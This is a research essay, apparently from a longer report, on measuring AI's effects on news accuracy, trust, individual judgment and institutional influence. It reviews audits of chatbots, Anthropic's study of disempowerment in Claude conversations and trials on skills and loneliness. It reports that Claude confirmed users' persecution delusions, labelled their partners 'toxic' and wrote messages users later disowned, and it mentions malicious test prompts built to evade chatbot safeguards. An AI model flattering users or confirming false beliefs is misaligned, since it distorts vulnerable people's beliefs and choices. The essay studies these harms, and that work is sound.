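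Platforms hold the data on how many people see a piece of content, and outsiders' access to it has worsened in some ways since ChatGPT's release. Twitter, now X, ended researchers' free access to its data feed in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and fact-checkers used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which CrowdTangle mostly lacked, but researchers have to apply for access and newsrooms generally don't qualify.

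Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let eligible researchers use data that is already public, such as the view count on a post. For data that isn't public, researchers can apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then orders the platform to provide what they need to study "systemic risks", including risks to elections. Researchers have been able to apply only since late October 2025, so an observatory can't use this process to find out what people saw during the 2024 elections unless the platform kept the records.

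The European Digital Media Observatory could benefit a lot from this law, because its network includes universities as well as fact-checkers. Without platform data, it can count how many of its members' fact-checks involve AI-made content each month. That count helps spot new techniques, but it depends on which claims fact-checkers choose to investigate, and they have good reason to pick claims that are already spreading.

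With access, the observatory could avoid much of the difficulty by asking for a random sample of *views* instead of posts. A video with a million views would then be a million times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single view, so the share of AI-made items in the sample would directly estimate their share of all views. With a sample of 1,000 views and a true share of 1%, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points.

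People would have to check the sampled items by hand. If AI content gets only 1% of views, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human work would produce about twice as many false alarms as correct detections.

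## Reliable information: accuracy, trust and the funding of news

Knowing how many people saw a fake doesn't show whether they ended up misinformed. Erosion of the information ecosystem is too broad to measure with a single number, but an observatory could measure at least five parts of it separately.

| Part | What erosion might look like | Who measures it repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of what people are told | A chatbot gives a voter the wrong election date | NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and public broadcasters, in 2025 |
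| Ability to tell true from false | A reader believes a forged letter and doubts a real one | Apparently nobody |
| Agreement on basic facts | Neighbours can't agree on whether crime has risen | Apparently nobody |
| Money for original reporting | A newspaper stops sending anyone to court hearings | Reuters Institute, mainly through data on web traffic |
| Diversity of sources | Most answers draw on the same three outlets | Reuters Institute, for the outlets people use, but not for those chatbots cite |

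Researchers have run experiments and polls on the two parts marked "nobody", but these don't form a series. The table leaves out trust in news, the figure journalists quote most, because people can trust bad sources and distrust good ones.

### Who gets news from AI

The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 *Digital News Report*, according to the University of Oxford. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that about 10% used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was 18% among the heaviest news consumers, compared with 7% among people who get news once a day. Most early users can therefore compare a chatbot's answer with other things they have read. Errors may do more damage if chatbot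 use spreads to people who can't make that comparison.

Use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not rise in the US, Britain, France or Germany, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

As with business adoption, the figure depends on what the survey asks. At its launch, the *Digital News Report* put British use of chatbots for news at 4% (One Man and His Blog, 2026). Three months later, the regulator Ofcom found that one in five Britons used AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026). Use is unlikely to have grown fivefold in that time. The Reuters Institute asks about standalone chatbots, and a broader question could also pick up the AI answers that search engines show. Those answers reach far more people. In a survey of nine countries, 57% of respondents had seen one in the past week (Simon, 2026), though many of those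 answers will have been about things other than news, such as recipes or train times.

### What counts as a wrong answer

The broadest audit of AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages and rated the answers.

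*EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that 45% of the answers had a significant problem and 31% had problems with sourcing. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% (EBU, 2025), so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. It also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant contributed a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, and Google could have lowered the overall figure by about ten points by bringing Gemini's sourcing up to their standard.

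The audit followed an earlier one by the BBC, which had found significant problems in 51% of answers. The EBU warns against comparing that figure directly with the 45% found across 22 broadcasters, though the BBC's own results did show some improvement. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures, and it doesn't appear to have repeated the audit since. The raters also worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for audiences and want governments to regulate the assistants.

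NewsGuard tests chatbots much more often, at first every month and now every quarter. In each round, its analysts choose 10 false claims from the news and write three prompts for each, according to Euronews (2025): a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. With 11 chatbots, that makes 330 answers. The headline in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) leaves out half of what happened:

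| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard published the first two rows, and the third is the remainder. False answers nearly doubled, but correct ones also became more common, because chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining to answer. The false share of the answers they gave rose from 26% to 35%. Whether users were worse off depends on where they had gone for information when a chatbot declined. Someone who read a newspaper instead was probably better off when the chatbot didn't answer.

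The results also vary widely from round to round. Chatbots repeated false claims in 94 of 330 answers in June 2025, or 28%, according to Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*. The share fell to 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), then rose to 35% in August. If NewsGuard had ended its comparison a month earlier, it would have found a rise of two points in a year, not 17. Each round tests only 10 claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats on every prompt adds 10 points. Averaging a year of monthly rounds would cover 120 claims and smooth out much of this variation, but a year of quarterly rounds covers only 40. The January 2026 rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), well within the earlier range.

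*LLMs grooming or data voids* makes the most detailed criticism of NewsGuard. It examines a March 2025 report in which NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. The paper objects that NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. In the paper's own test of four chatbots, only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim.

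This doesn't refute the 33% figure, because the critics took only five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard and ran them some weeks later. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that chatbots improve as debunks of a claim appear online, so late replications will differ. That is plausible, but it also means outsiders can't check a published rate unless NewsGuard releases the answers it coded.

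NewsGuard includes leading and malicious prompts in its tests because real people use chatbots in these ways. But it averages the results with those for neutral prompts, so malicious prompts get a third of the weight. Suppose chatbots give false answers to 20% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 55% of malicious ones. The published rate would be 35%, though someone asking a neutral question would get a false answer 20% of the time. Separate rates would be more useful, because helping a propagandist and misinforming a reader are different harms.

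NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells data on false claims to AI companies. It normally publishes only combined results, but it offered people who work at AI companies a version naming each chatbot, according to its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). On its page for the May 2026 round, it gives no failure rate and asks readers to fill in a form for the full report. NewsGuard gains when its figures are alarming, though none of this makes them wrong. Other observatories also repeat the figures, which can make a single measurement look like two. For example, the OECD's monitor gave the August 2025 audit its own entry, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025).

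In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test how six chatbots handled foreign propaganda, and published the coding rules. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they failed to challenge the stories at all in 12 of 180 answers. The remaining answers, roughly 30, were muddled. Meta AI, for example, attributed an invented story to the French magazine *Le Point*, then cautioned in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

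A study by Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, found much worse figures for elections, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

| Audit | Questions | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | General news | Any significant problem | 45% |
| | | Major inaccuracy | 20% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims, three kinds of prompt | Repeats the claim | 28% |
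| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | Kremlin claims | Supports the claim | 5% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| | | Any failure of accuracy, bias or source selection | 90% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Foreign propaganda | Doesn't challenge the claim at all | 7% |
| | | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |

None of these rates measures how often an ordinary person gets a wrong answer about the news, because the auditors chose the questions. An AI company could supply a random sample of its users' news questions, and auditors could then check the answers.

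### Why falling trust is ambiguous

In 2026, 37% of people surveyed for the *Digital News Report* said they trusted most news most of the time. This was three points lower than in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post, and the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began measuring trust in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets. The 2015 report covered only 12 countries, so comparisons with it need some care.

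A fall in trust would be bad news if people had stopped believing accurate reports, and good news if they had stopped believing false ones. Psychologists separate the two by measuring *discernment*, which is belief in true items minus belief in false items. Suppose a survey shows people equal numbers of true and false headlines:

| | At first | More sceptical | More gullible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe true headlines | 70% | 60% | 75% |
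| Believe false headlines | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| Discernment | 40 points | 40 points | 30 points |
| Average belief | 50% | 40% | 60% |

If trust is measured as average belief, it falls by 10 points in the sceptical case, even though people are just as good at telling true from false. In the gullible case it rises by 10 points, while people get worse at telling true from false. Someone who tracked only trust would therefore see a problem in the sceptical case and miss the one in the gullible case.

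Discernment, the difference between the shares of true and false items that people believe, can also mislead, because most of the news people see is true. Suppose 95% of it is. At first, people accept 70% of the true items and reject 70% of the false ones, so they are right 70% of the time. After becoming more sceptical, they accept 60% of the true items and reject 80% of the false ones, so they are right 61% of the time (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 80). Their discernment is still 40 percentage points, but they make more mistakes, nearly all of them by rejecting true items. An observatory should therefore publish the rates of belief in true and false items, not just the difference.

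Experiments suggest that warnings about AI push people towards this kind of scepticism. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that real videos were fake, and didn't help them spot the fakes. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate whether it was true or false, though the effect was a third as large as that of labelling it "false".

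These experiments measure reactions within minutes, so they can't show that years of talk about deepfakes have lowered trust in news, but they do suggest that warnings about deepfakes could lower trust as well as the deepfakes themselves. An observatory that publicises every alarming number could therefore add to the fall in trust it is trying to measure.

Trust in chatbots is just as hard to interpret. In the *Digital News Report*, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 44% of those who use them. In the nine-country survey that Simon describes, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. Users may know from experience that the answers are good, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them. Neither survey measured whether the answers people trusted were right.

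### When AI improves accuracy

Audits usually measure chatbots against perfect accuracy, but without a chatbot, users would have tried a search engine, asked a friend or not looked at all. NPR made a more useful comparison by putting its 30 questions to four search engines. In 18 of the 120 searches (15%), the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The chatbots failed completely less than half as often.

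The test was lenient towards search, because one good link was enough to pass even if a reader would have clicked a bad one. But one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, and if it accounted for many of the failures, the average would be unfair to Google. Google objected that such questions are rare. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories.

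Conversation can also change beliefs that people already hold. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model answered their specific reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that showing people ChatGPT's fact-checks of headlines did not improve their overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed it less, and when it was unsure about a false headline, they believed it more. A well-documented conspiracy theory may be easier for a model to assess than a new headline. Both experiments used models that AI companies have since replaced.

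To combine the gains and losses, an observatory would need three quantities for each kind of question:

net change in accuracy = share of questions that move to AI × (accuracy of AI − accuracy of what people would have used instead)

It would then add up the results, giving more weight to subjects where errors do more harm. Of 1,000 questions like NPR's, about 150 would end in complete failure with ordinary search links, and about 67 would if all of them moved to chatbots. But if only 100 moved to chatbots and the other 900 were searches that now came with an AI summary that fails 20% of the time, there would be about 187 failures, more than before, even though chatbots are better than search. The example overstates the loss, because some people scroll past the summary to the links, but it shows that a product's popularity matters as much as its score.

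Nobody can do this calculation for real news questions yet, because the shares are in AI companies' records and the alternative is hypothetical. A simpler approach would be to randomly assign volunteers to use or avoid AI for a month, then test both groups on that month's news. Repeating the trial every year would measure gains and losses together.

### The money behind the answers

Chatbots' accuracy also depends on other people's reporting. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of those that none had covered. Fact-checkers may choose stories that newspapers have already debunked, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference. A fact-check is also not always enough. When the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims, it received misinformation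 both before and after publishing its fact-checks.

If AI answers take away the income that pays for reporting, they could look accurate for years while the reporting they depend on declines. Search engines sent publishers a third fewer visitors in 2025, according to the AI News Dashboard, which attributes the figure to a Reuters Institute report based on 280 news executives in 51 countries. The publishers expected a further fall of 43% within three years. Together, the two falls would leave publishers with 38 search visitors for every 100 they had before. The 43% is only a forecast, and it comes from people who have a strong reason to stress their losses when they negotiate with Google.

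A news site that loses a third of its search traffic may lose less than a third of its income. If search brings in 30% of its visits, it loses 10% of its visits, and a smaller share of its revenue if subscribers come directly. The drop in search traffic may also have causes other than AI. In the 2026 *Digital News Report*, social media and video networks overtook publishers' own sites and apps as a source of online news for the first time, by 54% to 51%.

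The Pew Research Center has better evidence on the role of AI. It tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. Part of the gap may arise because Google shows summaries for questions that have short answers anyway.

In 27 markets, 4% of people said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search. The 4% is easy to misread as a low rate of clicking among chatbot users. Only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4% is more than four in ten of those users. The Reuters Institute cautions that people may misremember or exaggerate how often they click. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify the news. The immediate loss to publishers therefore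 probably comes more from AI answers in search than from chatbots.

Traffic is still only a proxy for reporting, because a site can replace its court reporters with rewritten press releases without losing visitors, or lose half its visitors without cutting any reporters. The number of employed reporters is a better proxy, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics already estimates it every year.

The diversity of news sources could shrink even if total funding did not fall. Abu-Fadel mentions one study in which chatbots' citations were concentrated on a fairly small group of British publishers, and another in which Microsoft's Copilot often bypassed regional outlets in Australia. An observatory could track this with the effective number of sources, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared citation shares. Ten outlets with 10% of citations each give an effective number of 10. If one outlet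 has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, the number is about 3. The measure doesn't account for shared content, so ten sites that rewrite the same agency report would still count as ten.

### Candidate indicators

| Part | Best available candidate | Longest fairly consistent series |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Error rate on neutral news questions, compared with search | NewsGuard, from August 2024 at the latest, but with mixed prompts and new claims each round |
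| Telling true from false | Belief in true and in false headlines, published separately | None |
| Agreement on basic facts | Gap between political groups' answers to questions that official statistics can settle | None |
| Money for reporting | Number of employed reporters, with search referrals as a supplement | US occupational statistics, for more than two decades, with changes in job categories |
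| Diversity | Effective number of outlets that people use and that AI answers cite | *Digital News Report* since 2012 for the outlets people use; none for citations |

Two other series help to interpret these. The series on trust in news goes back to 2015, and the longest series on AI use for news starts in 2024. In the six countries the latter covers, weekly use of AI for news rose from 3% to 6% and then 9%, according to Simon.

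The Reuters Institute could begin measuring how well people tell true news from false by adding a dozen true and false headlines to its annual survey. The headlines would have to change every year, and a harder set would look like a decline in discernment. Exam boards deal with the same problem by reusing some questions from one year to the next, but this works poorly for news because people learn how the stories turned out. The institute would probably have to test each year's headlines on a separate panel first and choose a set similar in difficulty to earlier ones.

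## Individual judgment: signs of dependence in conversations with AI

Someone with accurate information can still leave it to a chatbot to decide what matters and what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large attempt to measure this in real conversations. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this paper studies individuals rather than institutions. It defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values.

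One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. After talking to an AI assistant, she might believe that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts but come under pressure to rank economic needs above the forest, although she cares more about the forest. Or she might know the facts and what she values but, because she is short of time, submit a public comment drafted by the AI that misstates her position.

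In the last case she could still have written the comment herself, so she has lost no skill. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation may lose the ability to steer by the stars but still get where he wants to go. Sharma and colleagues count deskilling as disempowerment only if people needed the lost skill to perceive the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. A change in behaviour doesn't count by itself. Neither does deference, since a patient who follows a good doctor's advice may get what she wants.

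This definition covers what happens to people, not what they are still able to do. Under it, someone who can't make a decision without AI but always gets advice that suits her isn't disempowered until the advice gets worse or the service shuts down. An observatory would therefore need to measure skills separately.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool to analyse about 1.5 million consumer conversations held on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those that remained from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion.

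The ratings measure *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. The researchers usually couldn't tell whether it had, because a transcript seldom shows a person's real values. Anthropic gives the rates for severe potential. The rates in the last column are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Severe | Moderate or severe |
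|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |

The ranking depends on the threshold. Distorted actions are the rarest problem at the severe level and the most common once moderate cases count.

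Even a rate as low as 1 in 1,300 (about 0.076%) comes to about 76,000 conversations a day if a large chatbot has 100 million daily conversations, which is the researchers' cautious guess. This is a count of conversations, not people, so someone who returns to the same delusion in ten conversations in a day adds ten to the total.

The rate for a more typical chatbot could be higher. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where the risk was close to zero. If none of the severe cases came from these conversations, the rate in the remaining 60% was about 0.13%, or 127,000 in 100 million. People use ChatGPT much less for programming, though it may respond differently to the same users.

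Personal subjects had the highest rates. At least moderate potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, according to the paper (the chart on Anthropic's website gives about 9.5%). The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software. In the worst conversations, Claude answered stories of persecution with "CONFIRMED", labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and wrote romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Claude agreed with what users already believed far more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. Users had usually asked for the judgments or messages.

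To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which covered the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these 350 ratings and came within one level on 96%. That is good agreement for such a subjective judgment, but errors of one level could greatly change the count of severe cases. Moderate potential for distorted actions was about 50 times as common as severe potential, so if Opus wrongly rated just 2% of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would account for the entire severe count. Opus could also have rated some severe cases too low, and 50 conversations are too few to rule out either kind of mistake. The figure for distorted beliefs is less sensitive to such mistakes, because moderate cases were only about five times as common as severe ones.

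### What one transcript hides

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her husband is manipulating her, and Claude firmly tells her that he is. The transcript contains only her side, so Opus can judge whether Claude was too confident, but not whether its answer made her beliefs more or less accurate.

The study also couldn't link conversations from the same person. Someone who asks Claude every day what to wear, how to answer her sister and whether to speak up in a meeting might get a "mild" rating each time, even though she has handed over many of her everyday decisions. Like Anthropic's other usage records, the study's data also don't show what people do after closing the chat. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic lists 24 behaviours that make up skilled use of AI, and 13 of them happen outside the chat, including being honest with others about AI's role in one's work.

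Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users seemed to have done something that wasn't true to themselves. Some came back to say "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had written.

The researchers found no sign that distorted value judgments had taken hold, but this is weak evidence that none had, because a person whose values have shifted will probably judge the change by the new values and see nothing wrong. The researchers think their rates are probably a lower bound, since few people return to a chat to report regret. That is reasonable, although they had only a handful of real examples to check this part of the classifier against.

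### A rise among people who give feedback

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations to which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The same classifier rated conversations from the whole period, so the rise doesn't come from a change of labelling model. Such a change may explain some of the movement in Anthropic's Economic Index.

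A rise in the measured rate of disempowerment potential could come from a change in who gives feedback. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 500 of them to complain that Claude got something wrong, and 30 of the 1,000 show disempowerment potential. If a better model then halves the complaints to 250, the same 30 conversations are 4% of 750 instead of 3% of 1,000. The measured rate has risen by a third, although users are not relying on Claude's judgment any more than before.

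The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. But a fall in complaints could also raise the rate within each subject. The increase came around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, which doesn't fit well with a sudden effect of new models. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Rating a random sample of all conversations every month would keep the results from depending on who gives feedback, and the December 2025 sample could be the first point in that series.

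### Leading a conversation and making the judgment

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the study by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab from Anthropic's pilot, seems more reassuring. The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Claude worked with little or no human input in 18%.

About 37% of all Claude conversations involved tasks that were "consequential" or "high stakes". Consequential tasks generally affected outsiders, were hard to undo or could be costly. High-stakes tasks included legal or financial decisions that nobody could reverse. Anthropic gives the combined share as over half of Claude conversations, but that figure leaves out the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess. Of the remaining conversations, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high stakes.

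Users generally took more care as the stakes rose. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. But users substantially reworked the output in only 52% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 60% of consequential ones, and more often asked Claude to explain it. Shao and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny in one passage and as a possible weakening of oversight in another. The counts fit both interpretations, since a user who asks what a clause means may be checking the contract Claude wrote or may intend to sign it regardless.

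The 72% is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' findings, because a person can lead a conversation and still leave the judgment to Claude. For example, a man might describe his marriage, ask Claude whether to leave his wife and demand a straight answer. He leads the conversation throughout while asking Claude to make the decision. Claude took the lead in only 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance, yet health is one of the subjects with the most disempowerment potential.

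The SALT Lab's labels have also had limited testing. For each question, the researchers compared Claude's labels with their own on ten public conversations. The labels initially agreed 56% of the time, so the researchers reworded the questions until agreement reached 100%. They used the same ten conversations to improve the wording and to test it, so the 100% is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations.

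### Taking the AI away

Transcripts can't show what people can do without AI, but an experiment can test it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, then gave them a quiz. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the 52 developers averaged 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, though headlines called it "17% lower". The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

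Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems. Half of them had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of those problems, compared with 11% in the control group. The experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test that people took before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers between the groups shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

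Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay, with or without AI. Students allowed to use AI did better on tests without it, both immediately afterwards and a week later.

The table gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A gain of 0.2 would put an average person ahead of about 58% of the group. The figure for the developers comes from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials.

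| Trial | Unaided test | With earlier AI access | Without | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Programming quiz | 50% | 67% | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | Knowledge of topic | 63.5% | 56.3% | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | Knowledge of topic | 53.9% | 50.0% | +0.21 |

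Incentives may explain much of the disagreement. The undergraduates knew that their performance would affect their pay, so they had a reason to learn. Liu's participants were paid the same however many questions they got right, and the researchers had given the assistant every answer, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?".

How people used AI also seems to matter. Developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026). In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and those participants later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to learn may have chosen hints.

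Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were correlated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. This is only a correlation, and the randomised trials lasted between 15 minutes and about a week, so nobody yet knows what years of use do. A person who gets worse at fractions is more like the sailor who can't read the stars than the woman with the misleading public comment. The increase in giving up, if it is real, is more worrying, because people need persistence to work out almost anything for themselves.

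### Company

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. The 14-day break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day break. Two weeks after the longer break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and the 14-day group also reported more autonomy and competence (0.18 each).

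The effects are small, and the participants knew which group they were in. The follow-up results are the least certain, because 76% of the 14-day group answered the follow-up survey but only 66% of the one-day group did. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison is biased.

The trial is still important because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not company. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. If that explains the result, part of the harm from AI use is that people talk to each other less. A classifier could miss this harm even if it read every transcript, because the requests themselves, such as for help with spreadsheets, could all be harmless.

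Trials of companion chatbots have found less of an effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. That trial introduced people to a companion, whereas Zhao's took AI away from people who already relied on it. In Zhao's trial, loneliness fell more among those who had used ChatGPT for longer.

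### Why approval can't be the alarm

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. AI companies already collect these ratings in huge numbers, but the finding suggests they can't rely on a fall in approval to show when people begin to lose their own judgment.

Users' approval of their conversations dropped below average only once there were signs that they had acted on a distorted judgment or sent a message they regretted. Approval is therefore a lagging indicator at best, and it doesn't reveal false beliefs even late, because users who had adopted one and seemed to be acting on it still rated their conversations above average.

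Suppose users approve of 80% of ordinary conversations and 90% of those in which they hand over their judgment to the AI. If the second kind grows from 2% to 20% of all conversations, overall approval rises from 80.2% to 82%, and a company that watched only overall approval would think its product was improving.

Training on approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained on people's preferences, one of those Anthropic uses to score answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had the model pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random, so it neither rewarded nor discouraged the behaviour.

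Asking people directly works a little better. In the undergraduate trial, students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, but they had just taken two tests without it, a comparison most users never get. In Zhao's trial, the gains in autonomy and competence weren't statistically significant at the end of the 14 days and appeared only in the follow-up survey. The break had no detectable effect on people's emotional state at either point, so a survey of mood alone would have missed the change in loneliness.

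Performance with AI is just as misleading a measure of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles scored systematically higher while using AI than they did afterwards on their own. An employer who tracks only finished work would see only the AI-assisted performance. Detecting a loss of skill requires testing the same people without AI repeatedly over years.

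## Human influence over institutions: proposed measures

People can keep their judgment and still lose influence over the companies, media and governments around them. The two losses may also reinforce each other. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working without AI, even if the teams' output departs from what people value. Dependence that begins in private conversations with AI could then change what organisations do.

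### The argument and its evidence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and consent. AI reduces that need, and competition pushes firms and governments to adopt it even if they would prefer not to.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that institutions treat people better when they need them. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxes from their citizens and can ignore those citizens more easily. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Norway fits this pattern less well, because oil wealth pays for about a quarter of its government's spending and it is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and most of its revenue still comes from elsewhere.

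The argument is more speculative for culture. An ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it would eventually run out of followers, which has limited how much damage ideas can do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its human followers were gone.

When one institution drifts away from people's interests, it can cause others to do the same, so the obvious remedy may not work. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. That would replace lost wages, but it would make citizens dependent on the government for income when the government no longer needed their taxes.

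### Objections and replies

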